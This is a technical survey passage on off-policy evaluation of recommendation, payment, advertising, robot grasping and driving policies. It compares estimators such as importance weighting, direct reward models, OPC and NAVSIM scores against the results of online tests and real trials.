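Even the best setting estimated gains for policies 11 and 12 that were about three times the real ones. It put policy 12 at 2.59 times the baseline and policy 11 at 2.68, when the online results were 1.56 and 1.49. The estimates for all 11 policies were too high, so the main cause can't be the exaggeration that tends to come from picking the highest of several noisy estimates.

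A baseline estimate that was too low would inflate every ratio by the same factor. This may explain some of the inflation, but not why it ranged from a factor of 1.08 for policy 4 to 1.80 for policy 11. Gruson and colleagues suggest that some of the discrepancy comes from treating each playlist's reward as independent of the others. A manager could not have used these figures to decide whether the expected gain justified the cost of a launch.

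Gruson and colleagues recommend normalisation with a relatively high cap because that combination agreed best with the online results, but they had no further policies to confirm the choice on. So 0.636 probably overstates what the same procedure would achieve on 12 new policies. The difference between 0.424 and 0.636 also amounts to only seven pairs out of 66, which is weak evidence for preferring one setting to another. Better reasons to normalise are the argument about lost reward and Criteo's separate data, where normalising also helped.

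### Comparing policies on the same log

The estimates in this study were noisy, but they all came from one log, so much of the noise was shared and cancels when two policies are compared. How much cancels depends on the covariance of the two estimates:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_A - \hat V_B) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat V_A) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat V_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat V_A, \hat V_B).$$

Suppose the estimates for two policies are 8.0% and 7.5%, each with a standard error of 0.5 points. If they came from separate logs, the difference of 0.5 points would have a standard error of 0.71, and the chance that the first policy is really better would be about 76%. If they came from one log and had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error would be 0.22 and the chance about 99%. (Both figures assume unbiased estimates and no prior reason to favour either policy.)

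For importance weighting, the paired comparison amounts to giving each record a single weight:

$$\hat V_A - \hat V_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi_A(a_i|x_i) - \pi_B(a_i|x_i)}{\mu(a_i|x_i)}\, r_i.$$

A record adds nothing to the estimated difference between two policies if both were equally likely to take the logged action. In *Δ-OPE*, Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024) simulated two policies with a tiny difference in value and found that their separate confidence intervals always overlapped, whereas paired estimates could detect the difference. In the simulation by Konishi and colleagues, the advantage of using one log disappeared once the policies differed enough for the weights to become extreme.

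Gruson and colleagues used the covariances to turn 12 estimates into a probability that each policy is the best. They collected the estimates in a vector $\hat V$ and the covariances between the policies' weighted rewards in a matrix $\hat\Sigma$, and then drew simulated results from

$$\tilde V \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\hat V,\; \hat\Sigma/n\big).$$

Each draw gives a value for each of the 12 policies, and therefore a winner. After 100,000 draws, a policy's share of the wins is its probability of being best. Counting second and third places the same way gives a distribution over ranks, which a team can use to choose several policies to test instead of relying on the one with the highest estimate.

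With normalisation, policy 11 was the most likely winner at every cap from 1 upwards, so the exact cap mattered less than the decision to normalise. Above a cap of 10,000, policies 12, 8 and 6 also had some chance. Without normalisation, only policies 4, 10 and 11 had a real chance of winning at any cap, and policy 12, the actual winner, never reached a probability of 1%. The simulation can't correct this, because it varies the results only by sampling noise and keeps any bias in $\hat V$. Its output is closer to the probability that a policy would come top if someone repeated the same offline evaluation on a new log than to the probability that the policy is best.

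The same difficulty affects conclusions about design choices. By pooling the simulated results, Gruson and colleagues estimated a 97% chance that reweighted production logs were the best source of training data, and a 0.01% chance that randomised logs were. Policy 12 did learn from reweighted logs, but the six policies trained that way averaged 1.39 times the baseline online, compared with 1.43 for the four trained on randomised logs.

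### When one track affects the next

A later experiment at Spotify tested the assumption of independent rewards. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions*, McInerney, Brost and colleagues (2020) studied the order of tracks within 15 popular playlists. They ran a six-week A/B test of four shuffling policies in summer 2019, with about four million users. One policy shuffled at random, and the other three favoured popular tracks, tracks the user was likely to enjoy, or tracks that sounded like the previous one.

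Rewards for successive tracks are clearly correlated. Users skipped 41% of tracks overall, but 78% of those that followed a skip and 21% of those that followed a track they had played. An estimator that weights each track separately doesn't account for this. Weighting the whole sequence does, but it requires multiplying ten weights together, which increases variance. McInerney and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the weight on a track's reward includes the weights of earlier tracks, but only as far back as the effective sample size stays above a threshold.

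The researchers used the random policy's log to predict how many of the first ten tracks users would play without skipping. The root mean squared error over the four policies was 1.89 tracks for whole-sequence weighting, 0.26 for separate weighting and 0.19 for the compromise. With separate weighting, the error hardly changed as the log grew from about 50,000 sessions to five million, which suggests that the independence assumption biases the estimates.

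The improvement is real, but the policies performed very similarly. Their online averages ranged from 5.86 to 6.09 unskipped tracks, so an error of 0.19 is nearly as large as the 0.23 gap between the best and worst policies. For listening time, the best estimator's error was 43 seconds, more than the 36-second range of the policies' averages. Errors shared by all four policies would cancel in a comparison, but McInerney and colleagues report only the size of the errors, which does not establish that the method could have picked the best policy.

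### Ranking scores checked against online tests

Many companies choose candidates with simpler scores than importance weighting. They use each model to rank the items from past searches or visits, and give it a higher score the closer to the top it places the items that users clicked or bought. The best-known score is discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which adds up the value of the items in a ranking, counting each item less the lower it appears. Normalised DCG (nDCG) divides DCG by the highest DCG that any ordering could achieve for the same search.

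The largest check of such scores comes from Amazon's product search. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared 114 pairs of ranking models online using interleaving, which merges two models' results into one list for the same shopper and records which model's products sell. Interleaving needs much less traffic than an A/B test. They also replayed about two million recent queries through the models and computed 36 offline scores, which differed in how they defined a relevant product and how they treated its position.

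nDCG computed from actual purchases among the top ten results predicted the online winner in 107 of the 114 pairs (94%). Among the 101 pairs with a statistically significant online difference, it was right 98 times (97%, with a 95% confidence interval of 92% to 99%). Picking the best score in hindsight is less of a concern here than at Spotify, because every score that used actual purchases was right on at least 94% of those 101 pairs.

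Scores that used an estimated purchase probability for each product did much worse, agreeing with 71% to 75% of all pairs at ten results. Yet they found statistically significant differences between models in slightly more of all possible pairs, 99.1% to 99.4%, compared with 97.9% to 99.0% for scores based on actual purchases. As with the cap of 100 at Spotify, a score can reliably detect differences between models and still put many of them in the wrong order.

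DCG can also serve as an importance-weighted estimate, and the item-by-item reweighting in *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* is a version of it. Suppose users view an item at position $k$ with probability $v(k)$, and that position has no other effect on their response. Moving the item from position $k$ to position $k'$ then multiplies its expected reward by $v(k')/v(k)$, so the estimated value of a new ranking policy is

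$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DCG}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i\,\frac{v(k_i')}{v(k_i)},$$

where the sum runs over the logged items and $n$ is a fixed count that puts the total on the scale of the online metric. Under the customary discount, $v(k) = 1/\log_2(k+1)$, a like on a video that moves from third place to first counts double.

Normalising breaks this connection and can even reverse the order of two policies. For example, suppose two visitors each see a page with room for one item. The first would give item A a reward of 1 and item B a reward of 0, and the second would give A 1 and B 2.5. Always showing B earns an average reward of 1.25, compared with 1 for always showing A. But if each visitor's reward is divided by the highest reward that visitor could give, B averages 0.5 and A averages 0.7.

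On the short-video platform's main feed, the daily correlation with likes was high for DCG but strongly negative for nDCG, between −0.8 and −0.9. Amazon's result, which seems to conflict with this one, came from a different kind of comparison. A correlation across days mixes the policy's quality with daily changes in the best achievable score, while comparing two models on the same queries holds that best score fixed for each query. When the study compared two policies in this second way, both DCG and nDCG got the direction right in all 20 cases. But those cases were four reward signals on five days of a single experiment, and all were known improvements, so always predicting an improvement would also have scored 100%.

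A higher offline score may predict an improvement in one online outcome and a decline in another. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) trained one model for the German retailer OTTO with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. They tested a different setting on each of five groups of users, with about 5.3 million impressions per group. A 1% increase in recall (how often the item a user clicked next was among the model's top 20) was associated with 0.9% more clicks per impression but 0.2% fewer purchases per click, though units sold still rose. The settings varied only the balance within one model, so the results don't establish that recall would correctly rank models of different designs.

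*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) takes the most care to avoid hindsight, though it evaluates a conversational assistant at Meta instead of a ranking system. The researchers run each candidate on 4,832 fixed conversations, and a classifier scores its replies by how likely the user would be to return within six hours. A calibration step then converts differences in score into predicted differences in engagement over a week. The researchers froze this calibration and computed every prediction before the corresponding experiment began, but settled the plan for analysing the results only afterwards.

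In eight later experiments with 113 comparisons, the raw classifier score predicted a clear effect in the opposite direction to a clear online effect 31 times, while the calibrated score never did. On F1, which combines false alarms and missed effects (100% is perfect), the calibrated score reached 81% and the raw score 34%. The two had been much closer, at 83% and 76%, on 286 earlier comparisons that included data used in development, so the raw score's later failure would have been hard to foresee. The calibrated score agreed best with the experiments when the two assistants used models of different capability, and less well when the capabilities were similar.

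## Payments at Adyen and ad incentives at ByteDance: can a learned reward model be trusted?

Criteo and Spotify relied on importance weights. Researchers have less often checked the direct method, which uses a learned reward model, against online results. Two recent industrial comparisons produced conflicting results. At the payments company Adyen, a reward model's estimates correlated negatively with the results of A/B tests. At ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin, a reward model's estimates came within about two percentage points of the outcome in all four A/B tests.

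### Adyen: weights from random exploration

Adyen processes payments for other companies. Before it sends a payment to the customer's bank, it can reformat the message, ask the customer to authenticate or make other adjustments (van Rooijen, 2020, *Optimizing payment conversion rates with contextual multi-armed bandits*). The reward is 1 if the bank authorises the payment and 0 if it doesn't. Contracts, card-network rules and fraud checks leave between 2 and 15 permitted actions per payment, with a median of four (Vangara and Egg, 2024, *Contextual Bandits in Payment Processing*).

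Adyen wanted offline estimates because its A/B tests were slow and often uninformative. Egg (2025), in *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, reports that 58% of the tests had been flat or inconclusive, wasting more than 20 weeks of testing time a year.

Adyen's production policy is almost deterministic. A model predicts each permitted action's chance of success, and the policy takes the action with the highest prediction, except on a small share of payments (1% to 6% in the experiments by Vangara and Egg) where it picks at random. Egg took the importance weights from this random traffic because it is the only part of the log from which each action's probability can be inferred. With four permitted actions, each has a propensity of 1/4. If the target policy always takes one particular action, records with that action get a weight of 4 and the rest get 0. These weights are much smaller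 than Criteo's, which were products of ratios across six slots, but Adyen has to discard most of its log to get them.

Egg computed offline estimates for A/B tests completed over a year and reported their linear correlation with the online results for each week. The correlation was above 0.8 every week for both plain and self-normalised importance weighting, consistently negative for the direct method, and around zero for the doubly robust estimate.

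The variance of the importance-weighted estimate mostly disappeared after about a million transactions. But if 90% of payments succeed and each has four permitted actions, a million randomised payments still give a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points for plain weighting and 0.06 for the self-normalised version. The best new policy that Vangara and Egg tested raised authorisations by 0.1%. A typical improvement would therefore be hard to detect with a million records, unless much of the noise cancelled when two policies were compared on the same log.

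Egg does not report how uncertain the correlations are, how many A/B tests they are based on, or whether they compare values or uplifts. The paper also lists root mean squared error as a measure but gives no figures for it. The number of tests matters because a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.99 with five tests, and from 0.55 to 0.92 with 20. Correlations above 0.8 for several weeks in a row are stronger evidence than one such week, but only if different weeks contain different tests.

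The observed correlation of 0.8 is at least plausible. If the true effects were normally distributed, all tests had the same standard error, and 58% of tests were inconclusive at the usual 5% level, perfect estimates of uplift would have a correlation of about 0.91 with the online results. Under these assumptions, a correlation of 0.8 would mean that the offline estimates were very good.

### Why Adyen's reward model may have failed

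Egg writes that the reward model "gets around 80% accuracy in ab tests", which is hard to reconcile with a negative correlation. The paper doesn't define this accuracy. If it is the share of individual payments whose outcome the model predicted correctly, 80% is unimpressive, because predicting success every time would be right for about 90% of them. If it is the share of A/B tests in which the model picked the better policy, the model should have been useful for ranking policies.

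Even a model that predicts payments well can be useless for comparing policies. Whether a payment succeeds depends mostly on things like the card and the customer's balance, while the choice of action may change the average success rate by a tenth of a percentage point. A model can therefore be highly accurate using the card details alone, yet fail to identify which action works best.

That would explain a correlation near zero, but not a negative one. A likely further cause is that Adyen's policies choose actions by their predicted reward. Suppose a cautious policy sticks to well-tested actions, and its predicted and true success rates are both 90.1%. A bolder policy switches to rarely tried actions whenever their predicted reward is higher, and its predicted rate is 91% but its true rate is 89.8%. If the evaluation model makes similar mistakes to the model behind the policy, the policy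 that exploits those mistakes most will have the highest predicted success rate and the lowest true one. This explanation is an inference; Egg suggests only that the reward model may be misspecified.

The training data may also be a problem. Vangara and Egg tried an exploration method that chose promising actions more often than purely random exploration does. It raised the share of successful payments in the log from 87.4% to 93.5%, but a policy trained on that log performed 0.2% worse. They blame the shortage of failed payments, since a model learns what to avoid from failures.

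The doubly robust result is more puzzling. For a target policy that always takes action $\pi(x)$ in situation $x$, the estimate can be rearranged as

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \hat V_{\mathrm{IW}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\hat q(x_i,\pi(x_i)) - w_i\,\hat q(x_i,a_i)\Big].$$

When the propensities are correct, the added term averages to zero, so a bad model can affect only the noise in the estimate, and here it should reduce that noise. Even a model that predicted 0.9 for every payment would cut the standard error in the earlier calculation from 0.17 points to 0.06.

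Egg attributes the weak doubly robust result to the poor reward model, but that can't be the whole explanation if plain weighting worked on the same records. The two parts of the added term may have come from different payments, for instance one from all traffic and the other from randomised traffic. They would then no longer cancel, and the reward model's errors would affect the estimate. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened.

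### ByteDance: bonuses for watching advertisements

*Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a feature that offers app users a small bonus to watch an advertisement. The policy sets the size of the bonus. If the user accepts, advertisers bid for the slot and the platform earns revenue, but it pays the bonus only if the user watches to the end.

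Their offline scorer is a direct method with three learned parts: the probability that the user accepts, the probability that a user who accepts will finish, and the expected revenue $\hat m$ from an accepted offer. For a bonus of $a$, the predicted profit is

$$\hat q(x,a) = \hat p_{\text{accept}}(x,a)\,\Big[\hat m(x,a) - \hat p_{\text{finish}}(x,a)\,a\Big].$$

Suppose people have a 50% chance of accepting a 5-cent bonus, 80% of those who accept finish watching, and each accepted offer brings in 10 cents. The predicted profit per offer is $0.5 \times (10 - 0.8 \times 5) = 3$ cents. If a 6-cent bonus raises acceptance to 55% and completion to 82%, profit falls to about 2.8 cents, although more people watch.

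The scorer applies this formula to the logged requests of users held out from training, replacing each logged bonus with the target policy's bonus. It then adds up the profit for each user and averages over users. It keeps the list of requests fixed, so it does not account for any effect of a bonus on how many more offers the user will see.

ByteDance ran four successive A/B tests between March and June, each with more than 10 million devices per group. DESCN, the oldest policy, considers each offer on its own. TD3+BC and IQL learn from logs and take later offers into account. MB IQL also trains on artificial records from a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows an action. For the backtest, Zhao and colleagues scored each pair of policies on logs from shortly before the launch, and also ran fitted Q evaluation (FQE). The table shows changes in net profit per user.

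| Test | Old policy → new policy | Online | Scorer | FQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | DESCN → TD3+BC | +7.7% | +9.0% | +9.5% |
| B | TD3+BC → IQL | −0.9% | −2.4% | −1.3% |
| C | TD3+BC → MB IQL | +8.0% | +8.2% | +3.6% |
| D | MB IQL → IQL | −6.6% | −8.6% | negative |

For test D, the table shows only the direction of the FQE estimate, which Zhao and colleagues report as correct. The backtest for test A used a model trained to imitate DESCN's recorded decisions, because the team had accidentally lost the original DESCN model.

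Four correct signs are weak evidence, because someone tossing a coin would get all four right one time in 16. The online difference in test B was far from significant ($p = 0.97$), so there was no clear sign to predict, and the chance of guessing the other three is one in eight. Those three are not independent either, because test D deliberately undid the improvement from test C, and anyone who knew the result of C would have expected D to show a loss.

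The sizes are more informative. The scorer's average error was about 1.3 percentage points, while the three clear effects were between 6.6% and 8.0%. FQE predicted less than half of the gain in test C. However, these are backtests. ByteDance also uses the scorer to decide which policies to try online, so the A/B tests cannot show how many good policies the scorer wrongly rejects.

### Five policies on one log

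Zhao and colleagues also scored all the deployed policies on a single log, recorded while DESCN was the production policy. IQL appears twice because the team retrained it on newer data for test D. The scores are relative to the profit recorded in the log.

| Policy | Scorer | FQE |
|---|---|---|
| DESCN (copy) | −2.0% | −1.5% |
| TD3+BC | +1.8% | +3.0% |
| IQL from test B | +2.5% | +3.1% |
| MB IQL | +7.9% | +8.4% |
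| IQL from test D | +2.1% | +8.0% |

By FQE's estimates, switching from MB IQL to the IQL policy from test D would reduce profit by 0.4%. By the scorer's estimates, the reduction would be 5.4%. The actual reduction was 6.6%.

A possible reason is that FQE used only the information available to the deployed policy, while the scorer also used context that other ByteDance systems had at the time of the user's request. Adding this context reduced the scorer's total absolute error in predicting revenue from 83% of actual revenue to 32%. In test D, IQL produced 24% more advertisement views but 5% less revenue. Zhao and colleagues think it gave bonuses to many users whose views were worth little to advertisers. A method that doesn't distinguish valuable views from less valuable ones would overrate such a policy, but they did not test whether giving FQE the extra context would fix its ranking.

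The scorer may overestimate newly trained policies. A new MB IQL policy trained on records from this log scored +20.8% on the log's held-out users, compared with +7.9% for the version that had run online. Some of the difference may be real, since the new policy learned from the same period. But the scorer learned from the same training users as the policy, so both may make the same errors. Zhao and colleagues warn that the scorer and the world model used in training have similar inputs and targets, which could lead to overestimates.

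The scorer is also less reliable for bonuses that differ from those it was trained on. The log contains bonuses that were randomly varied by up to 50% from DESCN's choices. When Zhao and colleagues trained a scorer only on variations of up to 20%, its revenue error was 30% within that range and 99% on the rest of the log. They conclude that the scorer's rankings can be trusted only for policies that stay close to the logged bonuses.

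### Drift between log and launch

The common log also gives a rough idea of how much using an older log reduces accuracy. The scorer's estimates from it, converted into the changes that the four A/B tests measured, are +3.9%, +0.7%, +6.0% and −5.4%. Their average error is 2.2 points, compared with 1.3 for logs from just before each launch. Age may not be the only cause, because the more recent logs also came from different production policies. The largest deterioration was in test A, where the scorer, using the common log, predicted only half the gain.

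Payments can change more abruptly. Van Rooijen gives the example of a bank that changes its fraud system and suddenly blocks payments it used to accept. In an early two-month comparison at a streaming company, the learned policy's advantage varied as conditions changed and became clearer again after retraining.

The estimated uplift is still roughly right after a change like this if both policies lose about the same amount, as when the bank starts rejecting an extra 2% of all payments. But if the bank starts rejecting the message format that only the new policy uses, an improvement can become a loss, and nobody could detect this from earlier logs.

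Analysts can try to forecast the change. One method, which Shimizu and colleagues use as a baseline, estimates a policy's value in each past period, fits a trend and extends it. Short periods leave few records for each estimate, though, and a trend can't foresee a sudden break. Their own estimator, which gives extra weight to records from similar times, has a bias equal to the average of

$$\big[q(x,t,a) - q(x,t',a)\big] - \big[\hat q(x,t,a) - \hat q(x,t',a)\big],$$

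where $t$ is the time of a matching record, $t'$ is the future date, $q$ is the true expected reward and $\hat q$ is the reward model's prediction. The model can be wrong about the level of rewards as long as it is right about the change. If authorisations fall by 2 points and the model predicts a fall of 1.5, the estimate will be half a point too high. This helps with weekends and seasons, but a bank's next change to its fraud rules may have no precedent in the log.

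### Why the two verdicts differ

No experiment tests which of the possible explanations is correct. ByteDance reported no importance-weighted estimate, so its results don't show that a reward model was the best choice there.

The size of the effects probably matters most. An error of 1.3 points did little harm at ByteDance, where the successful policies gained about 8%. At Adyen, where a 0.1% gain meant an estimated 9 million extra payments a year, a reward model with the same error would not help to choose between policies.

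Rewards were also easier to predict at ByteDance. Its log varied the bonuses at random around the production policy's choices, while Adyen randomised only a few percent of payments. A bonus is an amount of money, so responses to 5 and 6 cents help predict the response to 5.5 cents. Adyen treats each combination of adjustments as a separate action, and the success of one combination may be little help in predicting the success of another. ByteDance's training methods also discouraged policies from moving far from the logged bonuses. Its extra context and recent logs may have helped too. Egg doesn't say how close in time Adyen's logs were to its A/B tests.

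Some companies go further and build simulated users, which choose what to click or buy in response to a policy. *AlignUSER* (2026) tests a simulator based on a language model against 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform. Its estimates of how many pages people would visit had a higher rank correlation with the real results than rival simulators' estimates did. But when *UserArena* (2026) ran several simulators on two ranking policies from one A/B test in online shopping, AlignUSER reproduced only 2% of the real change in click rate. The best simulator reproduced 71%, and two general-purpose models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overestimated the change. A single test is weaker evidence than 55, and the two studies measured different outcomes, but a company would still be unwise to adopt a simulator just because it worked well on another company's platform.

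## Robot grasping and driving: scoring policies on recorded trials

Importance weighting needs some overlap between the recorded actions and those of the target policy, and there is almost none when a robot policy is deterministic. A grasping policy takes a camera image and outputs a gripper movement as a few real numbers. It gives probability 1 to one exact movement, which the log almost never contains, so nearly every importance weight is zero. Counting near misses as matches helps little, because the actions have to match at every step. If each logged action has a one in ten chance of being close enough, independently of the others, only one 20-step attempt in $10^{20}$ will match throughout. Importance weighting also requires the propensities, the probabilities with which the logging policy chose the recorded actions, and these are often unknown.

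One version of the direct method needs a model that predicts the next camera image, which researchers could not yet build reliably in 2019. Another version, FQE, avoids predicting images but has to learn a new Q-function for every candidate policy. In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) aimed only for a score that ranks policies correctly, without estimating their success rates.

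### Can success still follow this action?

Irpan and colleagues' method applies to tasks that end in either success or failure, and to policies that choose the action with the highest value under a learned Q-function. They call an action feasible if some policy could still succeed after it, and catastrophic if none could. Closing the gripper on empty air at the last permitted step is catastrophic, while a clumsy early movement is usually feasible.

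Let $\epsilon$ be the average probability per step that a policy takes a catastrophic action after making no earlier mistake. Let $c$ be the largest probability that bad luck ruins the attempt after a feasible action. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the success rate is then at least

$$1 - T(\epsilon + c).$$

With 20 steps, a 1% error rate and no failures caused by chance ($c = 0$), the policy is guaranteed to succeed at least 80% of the time. At a 5% error rate, the guaranteed success rate falls to zero. The guarantee is most useful when the dynamics are deterministic, because $c$ is then zero.

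The difficulty is that the log labels only some of the actions. Every action in a successful attempt must have been feasible, but when an attempt fails, the log doesn't show which action caused the failure, and many of the actions before it may have been fine. The log therefore contains feasible and unlabelled actions, but none that are known to be catastrophic.

A standard identity gets around this. If a share $p$ of all actions is feasible, then for any quantity $f$,

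$$(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{catastrophic}}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[f] - p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{feasible}}[f].$$

Both averages on the right can come from the log, with the successful attempts standing in for all feasible actions. Irpan and colleagues set $p = 1$, on the grounds that $\epsilon$ concerns situations reached without a mistake, and an expert in those situations would take only feasible actions. The result is no longer a literal error rate, but it still measures how well the Q-function separates successful attempts from the rest. Reversing the sign, so that higher is better, gives two scores:

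$$\mathrm{OPC} = \Pr_{\text{success}}(Q > b) - \Pr_{\text{all}}(Q > b), \qquad \mathrm{SoftOPC} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{success}}[Q] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[Q].$$

Off-policy classification (OPC) sets its threshold $b$ separately for each Q-function to maximize the score, so having high or low values overall does not improve a Q-function's score. SoftOPC uses the Q-values themselves and averages them within each attempt so that long attempts do not dominate.

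Suppose 40% of the logged attempts succeeded, and the Q-values average 0.7 in those attempts and 0.4 in the failures. The overall average is 0.52, so SoftOPC is $0.7 - 0.52 = 0.18$. On any log, SoftOPC equals the gap between the average Q-values of successes and failures multiplied by the share of failures, here $0.3 \times 0.6$.

Both scores apply the target policy's Q-function to actions that some other policy took, so they don't measure what the target policy would do. Using them to predict its performance assumes that a Q-function that rates those actions accurately will also lead the policy to choose good ones. Irpan and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption. It would fail if the Q-function rated every logged action correctly but overrated an untried movement, because the policy would then choose that movement.

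### Fifteen models on real robots

The main test used 15 models that grasp objects from a bin. Seven had learned only in simulation, and the other eight had also practised on real robots, with 2,000 to 5,000 grasps each. Seven robot arms each made 102 attempts with every model, or 714 per model, and the models' success rates ranged from 17% to 91%. The off-policy scores came from 4,000 other real attempts, recorded under two policies that succeeded 28% and 51% of the time.

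Irpan and colleagues compared their scores with three measures of how well a Q-function fits the log. The best known is the temporal-difference error, the squared difference between $Q$ for a logged action and the reward plus $Q$ one step later. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation in real success rates that a straight-line fit explains.

| Score | Rank correlation with real success | $R^2$ |
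|---|---|---|
| SoftOPC | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| OPC | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Sum of advantages | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Temporal-difference error | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Corrected Monte Carlo error | −0.15 | 0.01 |

The correlation for temporal-difference error also has the wrong sign, since models with larger errors tended to grasp better. A Q-function can have large errors and still define a good policy, because only the order of its values determines which action the policy takes. Doubling every Q-value leaves the policy unchanged but not the error. (SoftOPC would double too, so it suits Q-functions on a common scale. Those in the grasping test all lay between 0 and 1.)

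The models' success rates ranged from 17% to 91%, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve, but SoftOPC also ordered similar models well. Among the eight that had practised on real robots, with success rates from 72% to 91%, it put 25 of the 28 pairs in the right order, tied one and got two wrong. The model with the highest score succeeded 88% of the time, less than 3 percentage points below the best model.

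The scores, such as that model's 0.166, are not success rates. To convert them, a team would first have to test several models on the robot, and even a straight line fitted to all 15 models would typically miss the success rate by about 7 points.

The sum of advantages, which adds up how far each logged action's Q-value falls below the highest Q-value in the same state, had rank correlations of about 0.8 in simulated grasping. That fell to 0.50 on real robots, so success in simulation is weak evidence that an offline score will work on hardware. Randomness also weakened OPC, whose rank correlation in a toy task of six left-or-right choices fell from 0.50 with deterministic dynamics to 0.08 when random actions replaced 60% of the chosen ones.

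### How closely does the policy copy the recording?

Many newer robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations and have no Q-function to score. Developers often set aside some demonstrations and measure the mean squared difference between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. This error uses no rewards, so it doesn't estimate the policy's value. It penalises a policy for reaching around an obstacle on the left when the demonstrator went right, but a brief mistake that makes the gripper miss may barely increase it.

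Li and colleagues compared copying error with SIMPLER, their set of simulated copies of real robot test scenes. They used six checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) and three tasks on a Google robot. The table shows each measure's linear correlation with real success rates.

| | Picking up a can | Moving objects together | Opening and closing drawers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying error | 0.464 | 0.230 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
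| SIMPLER, randomised appearance | 0.960 | 0.887 | 0.486 | 0.778 |
| SIMPLER, matched appearance | 0.976 | 0.855 | 0.942 | 0.924 |

Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on six policies, but the matched simulator did much better than copying error on every task. Its average MMRV was 0.056 (about 6 percentage points of real success), compared with 0.375 for copying error.

SIMPLER runs policies in a physics simulator, so it is not off-policy evaluation in the strict sense, but Li and colleagues used recorded demonstrations to tune the simulator. They replayed the recorded commands and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed the recorded path. They also placed a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm. Matching only some of these visual elements could make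 the evaluation less accurate. In the drawer task, matching the background and the drawer but not the arm raised the MMRV from 0.087 to 0.142, while matching all three lowered it to 0.050.

Most of these comparisons are backtests, but one was a forecast. In the simulator, changing the arm's colour affected a policy called Octo-Base much more than another, RT-1-X. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found the same difference.

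Later work confirms the weakness of copying error and is less favourable to SIMPLER. *AutoEval* (2025), which tests policies on real robots with little human help, found that ranking policies by copying error was worse than chance, because policies with lower error tended to perform worse in reality. SIMPLER was better but unreliable. One policy did very badly at putting an eggplant in a sink in simulation but had a high success rate on the real robot.

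### Small errors in a closed loop

Copying error is an open-loop measure, because the policy's actions don't affect what it sees next. On a real robot, which runs closed-loop, each action changes the next camera image. A policy that takes a wrong action on 1% of steps has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 steps. The mistake has little effect if the policy then recovers, but a policy that never recovers spends an average of 37 of 100 steps off course, or 114 of 200. The open-loop error is 1% in every case, because the demonstrations mostly show situations that a competent demonstrator reached.

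The pattern of errors also matters, because two driving models with the same squared error can drive differently. Suppose each is one degree off in its heading. A model that errs alternately to the left and right makes the car wobble, while one that always errs to the left puts the car 1.7 metres off its line after 100 metres, and probably out of its lane.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer from camera images and compared each model's steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed. The trips took place in the CARLA simulator, so even the "online" outcome was simulated. Among the half of the models with the lowest errors, the correlation between squared error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39. Of two models with similar errors, one crashed on every trip and the other completed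 most of them.

Improving the recordings helped more than changing how the error was calculated. Adding disturbances to the recorded driving raised the correlation to 0.54, and adding two side-facing cameras raised it to 0.77. The side cameras show roughly what the car would see if it had turned away from its path, so their images can be used to test whether the model would steer back. With only the front camera, switching from squared to absolute error gave a correlation of 0.61. Adding up errors over successive steps, which should reveal a steady drift, did not help.

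Codevilla and colleagues also tried choosing among models by counting how often the steering error was large relative to the recorded angle. In 12 comparisons between groups of models, this measure identified the model that drove best 10 times, compared with 6 for squared error.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the exercise in CARLA with more complex towns and more kinds of driving failure, and found even weaker correlations. They attribute this partly to uneventful recordings, in which rare dangerous moments hardly affect the average. They therefore give more weight to moments when the model is unsure, judged by how much its predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off. This improved the correlation by over 13% over earlier measures, but part of the gain may come from tuning, because the new measure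 combines several errors with optimised weights.

### Scoring plans on logged traffic

Newer driving tests check what a plan would lead to instead of how closely it copies a human. The benchmark in *NAVSIM* (2024) gives the policy real sensor data from one moment and asks for a four-second plan. A simple simulation moves the car along that plan on a map, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. This resembles a direct method with hand-written dynamics. The score is

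$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12},$$

where NC stands for avoiding collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision and C for comfort. A safe, comfortable plan with 80% of the possible progress scores 0.92, and one that leaves the road scores 0.

Scores depend as much on the choice of scenes as on the scoring formula. On unfiltered recordings, a blind policy that kept the car's speed and direction constant scored 79%, compared with 91% for human drivers. After the researchers removed the easy scenes and those with faulty labels, the policy scored 22% and human drivers scored 95%.

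Four seconds is too short to show whether a policy can recover from its own errors. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage to what became NAVSIM v2. Before any policy is tested, they generate artificial camera images from positions around the place where the human driver was after four seconds. The policy plans again from each position. If its first plan ended at $\hat x$, and the plan from position $x_i$ scores $s_2^i$, the combined score is

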